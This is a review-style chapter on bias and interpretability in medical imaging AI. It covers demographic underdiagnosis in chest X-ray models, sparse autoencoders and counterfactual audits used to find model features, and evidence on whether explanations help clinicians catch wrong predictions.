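When a model labels ill patients healthy, they may be harmed by waiting longer for a doctor. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) measured how often models made this error when trained on three public collections, separately and combined. In MIMIC-CXR, the only collection for which the study had race data, the error rate was higher for Black and Hispanic patients than for White patients. It was also higher for women, patients under 20 and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women, often had even higher rates.

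The same groups had fewer false positives, in which the model reports disease in a healthy person. This suggests that their scores were shifted towards "healthy", because a model that was simply worse at reading their X-rays would both miss more disease and produce more false positives.

Such a shift may come from the training data. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, report that 38% of the X-rays of Black patients in MIMIC-CXR had the label "no finding", compared with 31% for White patients. A network that recognised race and relied on this difference would add about 0.31 to the "no finding" logit of every Black patient, much as in the two-hospital example. But the Black patients were also two to five years younger on average, so a network could produce a similar shift by relying on signs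 of age. The labels may also be wrong, because a program extracted them from doctors' reports, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that doctors themselves underdiagnose some of these groups.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared radiologists with CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays and their written reports without separate disease labels. On 666 test images from Stanford, CheXzero was about as accurate as three radiologists or better, with AUCs of 0.917 to 0.938 for three findings. But its rate of missed findings differed more between demographic groups than the radiologists' rate did. For an enlarged space between the lungs, the model's gaps by sex, age and race were all larger than the radiologists', most of all between White men and Black women.

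A separate test used 480 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, balanced by sex, age and race. A simple classifier identified Black patients from CheXzero's activations with an AUC of 0.78. Three radiologists with more than ten years of experience in chest imaging did only slightly better than guessing on the same task. They recognised sex well but were much worse at judging age. The classifier identified the youngest adults with an AUC of 0.94.

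The comparison of missed findings is less certain than the paper's p-values suggest. Some are as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which is too small for a test on 666 images, so the tests probably compared repeated resamples of the same patients. The team also averaged the three radiologists' results, which can cancel out individual biases.

### A shared threshold or a worse ranking

Two groups can have different error rates even if a model separates ill from healthy patients equally well in both. Suppose healthy patients in group A have an average score of 0 and ill patients an average of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.16 detects 80% of the ill patients and falsely flags 12% of the healthy ones. If every score in group B is 0.5 higher, the same threshold detects 91% of the ill patients and falsely flags 25% of the healthy ones. The AUC is 0.92 in both groups, because adding the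 same amount to every score does not change their order.

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 117 chest X-ray models, built from nine public image networks and 13 findings. The AUC differed significantly by race in 40 models when they pooled all hospitals, but in none within either of the two hospitals that recorded race. Patients of different races came from these two hospitals in very different proportions, so part of the pooled difference by race was due to differences between the hospitals.

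The differences in false alarms persisted. In the Boston data, they were significant in 107 of the 117 models, and the group with the most false alarms had a median of 12 more per 100 X-rays without the finding than the group with the fewest. At Stanford, they were significant in 54 models, and the median difference was 6. When only patients of the same hospital, view and age band were compared, 88 models still had a significant difference. The view of the X-ray, one factor in Lotter's explanation, therefore does not account for the whole gap.

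A hospital might reduce such a gap by adjusting the threshold without retraining the model. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that thresholds for each group are hard to estimate for small groups, multiply quickly when groups overlap, and depend on racial categories with unclear boundaries. In the Boston data, a race difference in AUC typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be statistically significant, so smaller differences in ranking could have gone unnoticed.

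The same limit applies to skin tone. Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight skin cancer models on 5,000 images and found no significant difference by skin type in any measure. But only 689 of the images showed the two darkest of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, so the tests could have missed an AUC difference of 0.07. Unlike race in an X-ray, skin tone is a signal that a dermatologist can see and name. Drenkow and colleagues found no link between skin tone and diagnosis in the skin image collection they audited.

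### Encoded without being used

As with hospital signatures, a network can encode race without using it. Glocker and colleagues argue that being able to predict race from a diagnostic network's activations is therefore necessary but not sufficient for showing that the network uses it. If the average activations of two groups in the last layer differ by δₖ, and *w*ₖ are the weights for the diagnosis, the groups' average logits differ by:

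difference in logit = Σₖ *w*ₖ δₖ

Suppose a layer has two activations, and racial groups differ by 3 in the first and by 0 in the second. A new layer can be trained to predict race from the first activation. If the diagnosis is computed with weights of 0 and 1 on the two activations, the first has no effect and the groups' logits are the same. With weights of 0.5 and 1, the logits differ by 1.5, enough to raise a probability from 0.10 to 0.33. Even this difference would not prove that the model uses race, because the groups may differ in how ill they are.

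Glocker and colleagues therefore propose several further tests:

- **Comparison networks.** They also try to read race from networks with random weights, networks trained on everyday photographs, and networks trained only on White patients. If these reveal race equally well, training on diseases did not add the signal.
- **Matched test images.** They resample the test images so that the groups have similar ages and disease rates. This removed part of the gap in error rates, so that part came from differences between the patients tested.
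- **Joint training.** They train one network to predict disease, sex and race together, and check whether the activations that separate the races also separate ill from healthy patients.

According to Sutariya and Petersen, this line of work found that diagnostic networks encode race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs, which suggests little or no racial shortcut learning. However, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested a foundation model on 127,118 chest X-rays in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, and the Radiological Society of North America reports that the model's disease-related features differed significantly by sex and race.

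The best example of a model encoding a signal without apparent harm comes from mammography. In *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, Khara, Trivedi and colleagues (2024) trained networks to assign mammograms to the four BI-RADS density categories. A network trained to predict race from the same kind of images reached an AUC of 0.95. Yet the main density model chose the right category for 81.9% of examinations of Black women, 83.0% of those of White women and 82.2% of those of Asian women, who were absent from its training images.

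The team then froze the density networks and tried to predict race from them. The AUC was 0.79 for the network trained on Black and White women, 0.81 for one trained only on Black women and 0.83 for one trained only on White women. A network whose training images all come from one group cannot learn to link differences in race to density. Since race could be predicted just as well from the single-group networks, the signal was probably a by-product of ordinary image features. Accuracy could still be equal across groups if the predicted densities were too high for one group and too low for another. All the images came from one institution and one manufacturer's machines, and some of the team worked for Kheiron, a company that develops AI for mammography.

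These tests are all less direct than drawing ink around a mole, because nobody can change only the racial signal in an X-ray without knowing what it consists of.

### Fairness at new hospitals

In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, varying the diagnostic task, the demographic attribute, the training method and its settings. For each network, they measured how well its activations revealed the attribute and how much its rate of missed disease differed between groups.

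Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in the "no finding" task and 0.71 for race in detecting pleural effusion. This is stronger evidence that networks use the attribute than a single network could provide, because the encoding varied while the training data stayed the same. The correlation does not establish that the encoding causes the gaps, since a training method that removes demographic information may change other things too.

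Several methods closed the gaps on new images from the same hospital with little loss of AUC, but these gains often did not carry over to other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and attribute, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in 3 more the relation was weak. Choosing the network that encoded the least demographic information gave smaller gaps at new sites than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. For race, this evidence comes only from Stanford, the one new site whose collection recorded race. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, advises hospitals with enough data to train models on their own patients.

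Making error rates more equal between groups can also make a model's predicted probabilities less trustworthy. In the "no finding" task, networks with more equal error rates had larger differences between groups in calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match the actual frequency of disease. Not every demographic signal is a shortcut. Sex, for example, directly affects the risk of breast cancer, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues argue that in such cases a model should rely on it to the extent of its true effect.

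## Finding and naming features outside the clinical vocabulary

TCAV, concept bottlenecks and regressions on clinical terms all need someone to name the concepts first, and nobody can do that for whatever reveals a patient's race in an X-ray. Researchers can also start from the model, without a fixed concept set, and put what they find into words afterward. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches a model's activations for recurring patterns, which people or language models then try to name. Counterfactual images show how a picture would have to differ for the model to give another answer, and experts describe the difference.

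### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single activation in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to interpret on its own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites a list of activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are designed this way because a dataset may contain a great many concepts, but a single image or sentence contains only a few.

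The SAE has two parts. The encoder multiplies the activations *a* by learned weights, adds constants and sets negative results to zero, which gives the feature values *z*. The decoder multiplies each feature value by a learned direction and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction *â* of the original activations:

*z* = max(0, *W*₁*a* + *b*₁)

*â* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

Training lowers this loss:

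loss = Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *â*ᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ *z*ⱼ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises the total activity of the features. The developer chooses λ. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the largest feature values. Training needs no concept labels or diagnoses.

Suppose a layer has two activations, 3 and 4 for one image, and the SAE has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features can reproduce the activations exactly with values of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. The third can reproduce them alone with a value of 5, for a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the single feature. That is useful if the third direction represents one sign of disease. But if the first feature represents pleural effusion and the second an enlarged heart, which often occur together in heart failure, the same penalty favours a feature that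 merges the two.

The reconstruction is rarely exact. No feature describes the difference between *a* and *â*, so whatever the model computes from that difference is part of the unexplained remainder.

### Labelling the features of a radiology model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces features that are numbered but not labeled. To label one, an analyst looks for what the examples that activate it have in common. There are usually too many features to label by hand, so researchers often use a language model. They then test each label by asking a language model to predict, from the label alone, which new examples will activate the feature.

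Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, applied this procedure to MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts the findings section of chest X-ray reports. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on activations from the model's middle layer. The language model GPT-4o wrote a label for nearly every feature from 50 examples, half of which activated the feature strongly. The team then tested each label on up to 200 other examples and computed an F1 score:

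F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of predicted activations that occurred. Recall is the share of actual activations that were predicted from the label.

Only 288 features (1.8%) had labels that scored above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) had labels below 0.5, the level of random guessing. Scores between these limits can be misleading, because a label vague enough to fit every example would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Bouzid and colleagues found that recall was consistently higher than precision, a sign that the labels tended to be too general.

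The highest-scoring labels included ones for the placement or removal of chest tubes (0.96) and a winding or calcified aorta (0.89). Another described a writing habit, the use of "however" to introduce a possible problem (0.93). At the low end, 17 features shared the label "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings", which scored 0.50.

These results do not show that nearly half of the features are meaningless, because GPT-4o received only the text that came with each X-ray, not the image. The team doubted that a general model could read X-rays reliably. If a feature responded to a slight shift in grey levels that no report mentions, its examples would have looked like a random set of reports, and GPT-4o could not have named it. The procedure is therefore least able to name the features that radiologists do not write about. The SAE also had little visual material to learn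 from, because MAIRA-2 represents each X-ray as 1,369 pieces and the team used the activations for only the last one.

### Labelling features from images

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (March 2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used a labelling model that did receive images. They trained SAEs on representations of 909,873 CT and MRI slices from two foundation models, the biomedical BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3. MedGemma, a medical model that accepts images and text, described the 100 most coherent features from each. A separate run of MedGemma then picked the right description out of five for 70 of the 100 BiomedParse features and 83 of the 100 DINOv3 features. The four wrong descriptions belonged to other features chosen at random, so telling an abdominal CT from a brain MRI could be enough to choose correctly. MedGemma also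 received each scan's recorded type, orientation and anatomy, which probably steered the labels towards these familiar categories.

The study's main result is that ten features recovered 87.8% of BiomedParse's performance at recognising anatomy, measured by AUC. The full representation reached 0.907, so ten features reached about 0.80. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5, so it would recover 55% by the same measure. The ten features kept about 73% of the model's advantage over guessing. This is still a lot for ten numbers in place of 1,536, but the dataset excluded disease, and no expert checked the labels. Recognising a liver may need far fewer features than recognising a small tumour in it.

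*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) looked for features that might mislead a mammography model. Its sparse autoencoder had 16,384 features for each patch of the image. Keeping only about ten features with the highest average activity almost preserved the model's AUC in several tests, and removing more than ten of the most active features lowered it sharply. In a set of example images, seven of the top ten features for suspicious calcifications were active in the area annotators had marked. Others responded to the background, and one of these was active in images with and without calcifications, even after further training on the task.

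Nakka concludes that the model partly relies on confounding features. The evidence is weaker for the background feature, because a feature that is active in both kinds of image does little by itself to tell them apart. The experiment also removed features in groups, so it does not show what any single one contributed. Removing only the background feature and measuring the change in the score would be a more direct test.

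### Features that a pathologist named and removed

Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, asked a pathologist to name the features found by their sparse autoencoder. It could represent 2,048 features, but only 74 were ever active on 7.7 million patches of breast lymph node and prostate tissue, few enough for one person to review using the ten most typical patches of each. The pathologist judged that 75% of the features found in the lymph node data and 86% of those in the prostate data captured a single pathology feature.

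Sun and colleagues then trained a new classifier that receives only these features and adds up their weighted contributions. Its explanation therefore covers the whole logit, as in a concept bottleneck, but nobody had to choose the concepts in advance. Three of the ten features that contributed most to the prostate predictions showed blurred areas and tissue edges, which carried no diagnostic information. After the team set these and other artefact features to zero and retrained the classifier, accuracy on prostate slides stayed at 0.916 and the AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.964.

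A pathologist can recognise blur in ten sample patches, but might not recognise a slight difference between scanners. *EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) finds features that capture such differences without naming them. Witte and colleagues used 8,141 prostate tissue samples, each imaged under two conditions, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets of images apart from 3,840 SAE features. The features with the largest weights presumably reflect how the images were made, since the tissue is the same. They set these features to zero before training a model to predict whether the cancer would return, which improved its performance on images made under other conditions. The best number of features to remove depended on which images the model would be used on, and the method only partly separated biology from image acquisition. It also requires researchers to know which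 differences to look for and to have paired images that show them.

Filtering features for clinical relevance can reintroduce the limits of the clinical vocabulary. In *CXR-LanIC*, Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained 100 networks similar to SAEs on a chest X-ray classifier and obtained 1.5 million candidate features. They kept about 5,000, including 500 that they class as artefacts. One criterion was clinical relevance, judged by how well a feature matched the target diagnoses and the anatomy. A real sign of disease that has no name would have been less likely to pass. The 5,000 features do not yet have descriptions in words.

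### Objections to sparse autoencoders

An SAE does not give a unique list of what a model represents. Among the 61 MAIRA-2 features with labels scoring above 0.85, Bouzid and colleagues noticed seven apparent repetitions, such as two features for "elevation of the hemidiaphragm" (a raised half of the muscle below the lungs). Two such features may divide one concept between them, or differ in a way that the labels miss. Training the SAE again can also change the list, so a feature that appears in only one run is a poor candidate for a new medical term. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026) cites a paper on this problem by Paulo and Belrose, "Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features".

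A good label also does not guarantee that the feature has the expected effect on the model's output. Bouzid and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations while MAIRA-2 writes a report. If a feature represents pleural effusion, the new report should mention an effusion and otherwise stay the same. A language model compared the reports with and without steering for 7,906 X-ray studies:

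- For the most successful feature, only 11.3% of reports changed in the intended way and in no other.
- Steering the pleural effusion feature produced both intended and unintended changes in 27.4% of reports.
- About 35% of reports, averaged over the features, did not change at all.
- For some features, more than half of the reports changed in unintended ways and almost none as intended. Strengthening a feature for notifying doctors by telephone, for example, added a pneumothorax and a second effusion to one report.

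Some failures may come from the test itself. A report that already describes an effusion on both sides can't have another added, and findings such as effusion and collapsed lung tissue often occur together. But the unintended changes were common enough that a feature's label is poor evidence of what the feature does.

SAEs also find features in untrained networks. Wesp and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of BiomedParse with random weights. These explained 59% to 92% of the variance in the activations, about as much as some of the SAEs for trained models, but were much worse at recognising anatomy, with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.65. The team also scored how consistently a feature's ten most typical images showed the same few organs. Depending on the SAE's settings, the untrained network scored 0.04 to 0.20, the trained BiomedParse 0.04 to 0.39 and DINOv3 0.36 to 0.71. Training clearly matters,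 but the overlap between the first two ranges means that a consistent set of example images can come from an untrained network. Studies that report named features therefore need to run the same analysis on an untrained network.

Peng and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They describe two large evaluations of language models in which SAEs did worse than simple methods at detecting a given concept; in one of them, they also did worse at steering. They argue that SAEs are still useful for finding unknown concepts, meaning ones the researcher could not have specified beforehand, though they may be familiar once they appear. Blur on a prostate slide is unknown in this sense because it was missing from the concept set, even though pathologists already had a word for it.

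### The dermatology audit

The audit by DeGrave and colleagues used counterfactual images. A preprint appeared in May 2023 and the journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), in December of that year. The team studied five classifiers:

- **DeepDerm**, a reproduction of a well-known academic model that its developers had described as performing at the level of dermatologists.
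- **ModelDerm 2018**, an academic model. A later version received approval for the European market.
- **Scanoma** and **Smart Skin Cancer Detection**, two smartphone apps for the public.
- **SIIM-ISIC**, a smaller version of the model that won a melanoma classification competition in 2020.

None of them performed satisfactorily on a set of clinic photographs that they had not been trained on and that included many people with dark skin.

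For each classifier, the team trained one image generator on dermoscopic images and another on ordinary clinical photographs. A generator receives a picture and a target range for the classifier's score, such as 0.9 to 1. Training rewards it for meeting three conditions:

1. The altered picture looks real to a second network, which tries to tell real images from generated ones.
2. The classifier gives the altered picture a score in the target range.
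3. The generator can turn the altered picture back into something close to the original.

In an earlier version of the technique, the second network also received the target score. This could lead the generator to copy anything that real high-scoring images had in common, including features the classifier did not use. DeGrave and colleagues stopped giving the second network the target score, so that the generator would change only what affected the classifier's score.

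The generators made a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each picture, and the dermatologists compared the two versions with each other, not with the original. Any general side effect of the generator should appear in both. The team kept a picture only if, for all five classifiers, both versions fell on the correct side of the decision threshold and looked free of artefacts. This left 92 clinical photographs, to which they added 100 dermoscopic images, giving 960 pairs across the five classifiers.

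Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, examined the image pairs independently, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which version was which. They decided which picture looked more like melanoma, then recorded every difference they saw. For the first 100 pairs, they typed their own descriptions. The team grouped these into preset terms, and the dermatologists could then choose a term or type a new one. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set would take one reader about 24 hours.

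| Difference between the two versions | Direction in which it moved the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Darker pigment in the lesion | Towards melanoma, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| Atypical pigment network | Towards melanoma for DeepDerm and both apps, on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards melanoma |
| More prominent grooves in the surrounding skin | Towards benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm |
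| Pinker surrounding skin | Depended on the classifier |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards melanoma, in clinical photographs |
| More hair | Usually towards benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes towards melanoma in photographs |

Dermatologists use the first three signs, but the team found no literature establishing the other four as common signs of melanoma. In one case, Scanoma misclassified a harmless lesion as melanoma partly because the skin around it lacked prominent grooves. Skin texture may be somewhat relevant, since grooves can be a clue to the patient's age, past sun exposure or the part of the body, but colour balance is harder to justify.

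The team tested the colour finding by shifting the colours of 20,260 dermoscopic images by a fixed amount. Pinker images received lower melanoma scores from DeepDerm and higher ones from Scanoma, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. The largest average change was a 0.17 drop in DeepDerm's output. The same lesion could therefore get a different result under different lighting, and the two classifiers would err in opposite directions.

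The darker surrounding skin is more troubling and harder to interpret. It was the second most common difference in the clinical photographs, especially for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. Viewers cannot tell from the generated images whether the skin tone is darker or the lighting is dimmer. DeGrave and colleagues find both possibilities worrying, because cameras are often designed to prioritise accurate colours for light skin.

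The audit also found that Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which picture looked more malignant, although other classifiers were more accurate. A classifier whose judgments seem plausible to clinicians is therefore not necessarily the most accurate one.

### When experts see a change but have no word for it

DeGrave and colleagues let the dermatologists enter any difference they "noticed and could describe". A change could therefore go unrecorded because nobody saw it or because nobody could put it into words. In either case, the results would look as if the classifier did not use it.

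Free-text descriptions let dermatologists record features that have no technical term. One could write "more skin lines" and another "skin lines more prominent", and the team would count both under skin grooves. This works as long as they can agree on what they are describing. But a phrase can put a change in the wrong category. "Pinker background skin", for example, describes the patient's skin, but the tint often covered the whole image. The colour experiment confirmed that the classifiers were responding to an overall colour shift.

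The method also favours visible changes. DeGrave and colleagues started from a setting that kept the altered pictures very close to the originals, then relaxed it until they could see differences. This was necessary because a dermatologist cannot describe an invisible change. But classifiers can also respond to changes that people cannot see, which an audit with these settings is unlikely to reveal.

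How often the dermatologists recorded a difference does not measure how strongly it affects a classifier, because they might rarely note a subtle change that has a large effect. The team also did not measure how much of each score change the recorded differences together explain. They could shift colour on its own, but no existing technique could reliably add or remove most of the other signs separately. Rahman and colleagues later generated diffusion images with one control per checklist sign, which only partly solved this problem.

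DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, discusses image properties that models use and people find hard to recognise. Besides models that predict race, the thesis describes models that recognise a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which is difficult for ophthalmologists. In a follow-up study, researchers designed retinal measurements by hand and found a few that help identify sex, but these explained only part of the models' accuracy, and the models may not use them at all. DeGrave leaves open whether people could learn to see such properties or whether they are imperceptible, like the tiny alterations that can make a classifier fail on a picture that looks unchanged.

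The two methods can be combined. *SCALE* (November 2026) trains an SAE on pathology slides and treats each of the SAE's 12,288 features as a candidate concept for counterfactual explanations. This lets researchers change features that have no name yet, although a pathologist would still have to interpret the result.

### Do people need new words?

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people need new words for the concepts that models use. The premise is that humans and machines divide up the world differently, even where their concepts seem to match. On this view, understanding a model is a problem of communication. A new word lets people refer to a machine's concept without a paragraph of explanation, and it can be combined with other words.

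They also think new words protect against confirmation bias. If researchers find an activation that tracks positive and negative opinions and call it the "sentiment neuron", they will tend to assume that it represents what people mean by sentiment. An unfamiliar name reminds them that the two may differ. The same bias could arise in medicine with a feature labelled "atypical network".

Hewitt and colleagues take their best example of people learning a machine's concept from chess. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that were new to human players and taught them to four leading grandmasters. In their own, more modest experiments, Hewitt and colleagues added three new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. Two of the words taught the model human ideas, such as giving varied answers. The third stood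 for answers the model itself scores highly, so it was the only one that conveyed a concept from the model to people, as a medical audit requires. When the prompt asked for answers that were extremely good in this sense, the model gave them an average score of 3.8, compared with 3.2 when the prompt asked for the opposite. The researchers explained the new word in ordinary English, describing the answers as effusive and rich in language.

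Hewitt and colleagues also answer two opposing views. The first is that the gap will close by itself because larger models keep acquiring more human concepts. They reply that models which surpass people will by definition contain knowledge that people lack, so the gap may widen. The second is that people can describe anything new by combining existing words. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may always be possible, but say that the description can be too long to use. Nobody would want to describe a house each time instead of saying "house", so this disagreement is partly about convenience.

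The medical evidence so far gives some support to the view that useful model features mostly correspond to human concepts. The pathologist who worked with Sun and colleagues could interpret most of the 74 features, and the dermatologists described many changes in ordinary clinical terms. The tumour-adipose feature was a new measure of risk, but "tumour cells next to fat" describes it well, and naming it mainly gave pathologists something to look for and record. However, these results are biased towards nameable features, because people could report only what they recognised. The MAIRA-2 study scored almost every feature and could label few of them well, though this may be partly because its labelling model never saw the images.

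Even a feature that seems to mix unrelated things may be a single concept for the model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as the set of examples it applies to. On this view, a feature looks mixed if its examples match several human concepts, so whether it looks mixed depends on which concepts people have. If a feature responded to two skin diseases that dermatologists consider unrelated, the cause could be a flaw in the SAE or a real similarity that nobody has noticed. Finding out which would take more than the feature's label. It would take outside evidence of the kind that supported the tumour-adipose feature.

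Hewitt and colleagues add that a new word works only if the concept is close enough to what people already understand. A name for the racial signal in X-rays would let developers refer to it, measure it and try to remove it, but radiologists still could not check it.

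## Whether explanations help clinicians catch a wrong model

The dermatologists in the audit by DeGrave and colleagues had hours to compare pairs of generated images, whereas a doctor in a clinic sees one image, one prediction and perhaps one explanation. Many researchers still expect that explanation to work as a safeguard. Borra and colleagues, for instance, write that explanations let physicians check predictions against medical knowledge and detect when a model relies on artefacts.

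Studies with clinicians often mix four outcomes: liking an explanation, trusting the model, diagnosing better, and noticing that the model is wrong. Even the last two can move in opposite directions. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, let *a* be the share of cases in which the model is right, *p* the share of its correct predictions that the clinician accepts, and *q* the share of its wrong predictions that the clinician accepts. Then:

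clinician's accuracy = *a* *p* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

An explanation can raise a clinician's overall accuracy while reducing the share of the model's errors they catch. Suppose the model is right in 80% of cases, and a clinician accepts 80% of its correct predictions and 60% of its wrong ones. The clinician is then right in 72% of cases, accepting a correct prediction in 64% and rejecting a wrong one in 8%. If an explanation makes the model more convincing and the two acceptance rates rise to 84% and 68%, the clinician's accuracy rises to 73.6%, but they catch only 32% of the model's errors instead of 40%.

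### What clinicians say and what they do

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which people assessed explanations of image models. Of these, 33 included ten or fewer clinicians. The table shows the results of studies that measured an outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
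|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust in the model | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety when the model is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The results are positive for every outcome except safety, which few studies tested. Greater trust counts as a positive result here, but it helps patients only if the model is reliable. Clinicians' self-reports can also be inaccurate. In one reviewed study, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood a model's output.

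Skin cancer research has a similar gap. Allen and colleagues found that only 3 of 93 papers from 2023 on melanoma models compared dermatologists' performance with and without the model, while 66 compared models with each other.

Six of the 51 studies tested concept-based explanations. The largest involved 46 clinicians at six hospitals, who judged explanations of fetal ultrasound images. They found explanations that named anatomical landmarks and aspects of image quality useful in 75% of cases, and explanations that outlined structures in the image useful in 72.4%. These usefulness ratings do not show how often a clinician would have noticed a wrong result.

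Studies of prostate MRI allow a rough comparison of heatmap and concept-based explanations. In one study, ten radiologists rated heatmap explanations poorly, mainly because they marked the wrong places. A companion study, also with ten radiologists, found that such explanations did not improve lesion detection. A third study gave seven radiologists interactive concept-based explanations and reported better understanding, more trust and more accurate scoring on PI-RADS, the prostate counterpart of BI-RADS. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one. But the studies differed in design, and with groups this small, a few unusual radiologists could account for much of the difference in results.

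The review goes further and suggests that example-based and concept-based explanations support good judgement without making clinicians complacent. But in one of its own sources, Gallée and colleagues showed six clinicians scores for named attributes together with typical examples, and the clinicians became more confident in the model's wrong predictions as well as its correct ones. The review discusses this result under heatmap methods. Its strongest evidence for example-based explanations is a trial of counterfactual images whose 118 participants had no medical expertise.

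### Heatmaps next to wrong advice

Several larger studies showed clinicians wrong predictions with explanations. In an experiment that Ud Din and colleagues describe alongside their main results, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers designed these explanations by hand, so a technical fault in the heatmap method can't account for the result.

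Heatmaps sometimes add little even when the model's advice helps. Thirty-five neurosurgeons graded brain tumours with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that the heatmaps prompted were wrong. In a study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, adding more detailed explanations lowered accuracy compared with showing the prediction alone.

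A model that relies on a shortcut is wrong consistently, which is more serious than an isolated mistake. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this case in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians in the US to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician saw some cases without a model, some with an ordinary model and some with a deliberately biased one. One biased model tended to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which for the biased models could highlight irrelevant areas such as bone.

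| What the clinicians saw | Change from 73.0% accuracy without a model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

Heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven points of accuracy that clinicians lost when they used the biased models, a difference that could be due to chance. This is the most direct evidence on whether clinicians can use a heatmap to catch a model's shortcut, and most of the clinicians did not catch it.

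Prinster and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, tested two kinds of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays with 220 physicians. One marked the relevant area of the image, and the other showed similar images from earlier patients. When the advice was correct, physicians were right in 92.8% of cases with marked areas and 85.3% with similar images. When it was wrong, they were right in 23.6% and 26.1% of cases, respectively. Marking the area made correct advice more persuasive but did not help physicians reject wrong advice.

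### Concept explanations for dermatologists

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that explains its diagnoses in dermatologists' terms. Fourteen dermatologists labelled 3,611 dermoscopic images with signs such as grey patterns or thick branched lines, and the model learned to detect these signs. It diagnoses melanoma when it finds at least two of the melanoma signs. It then lists the signs it found and marks where they appear in the image.

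The team tested the system on 116 clinicians in three phases. They first diagnosed moles and melanomas alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation:

| Measure | Diagnosis only | With explanation | Could the difference be due to chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% | Yes |
| Agreement with the system | 77.1% | 79.5% | Unlikely |
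| Agreement when the system was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% | Yes |

Clinicians who also completed the first phase were 66.2% accurate without help, so the system's diagnosis alone accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the system by 18%. Because everyone went through the phases in the same order, practice may account for part of these changes.

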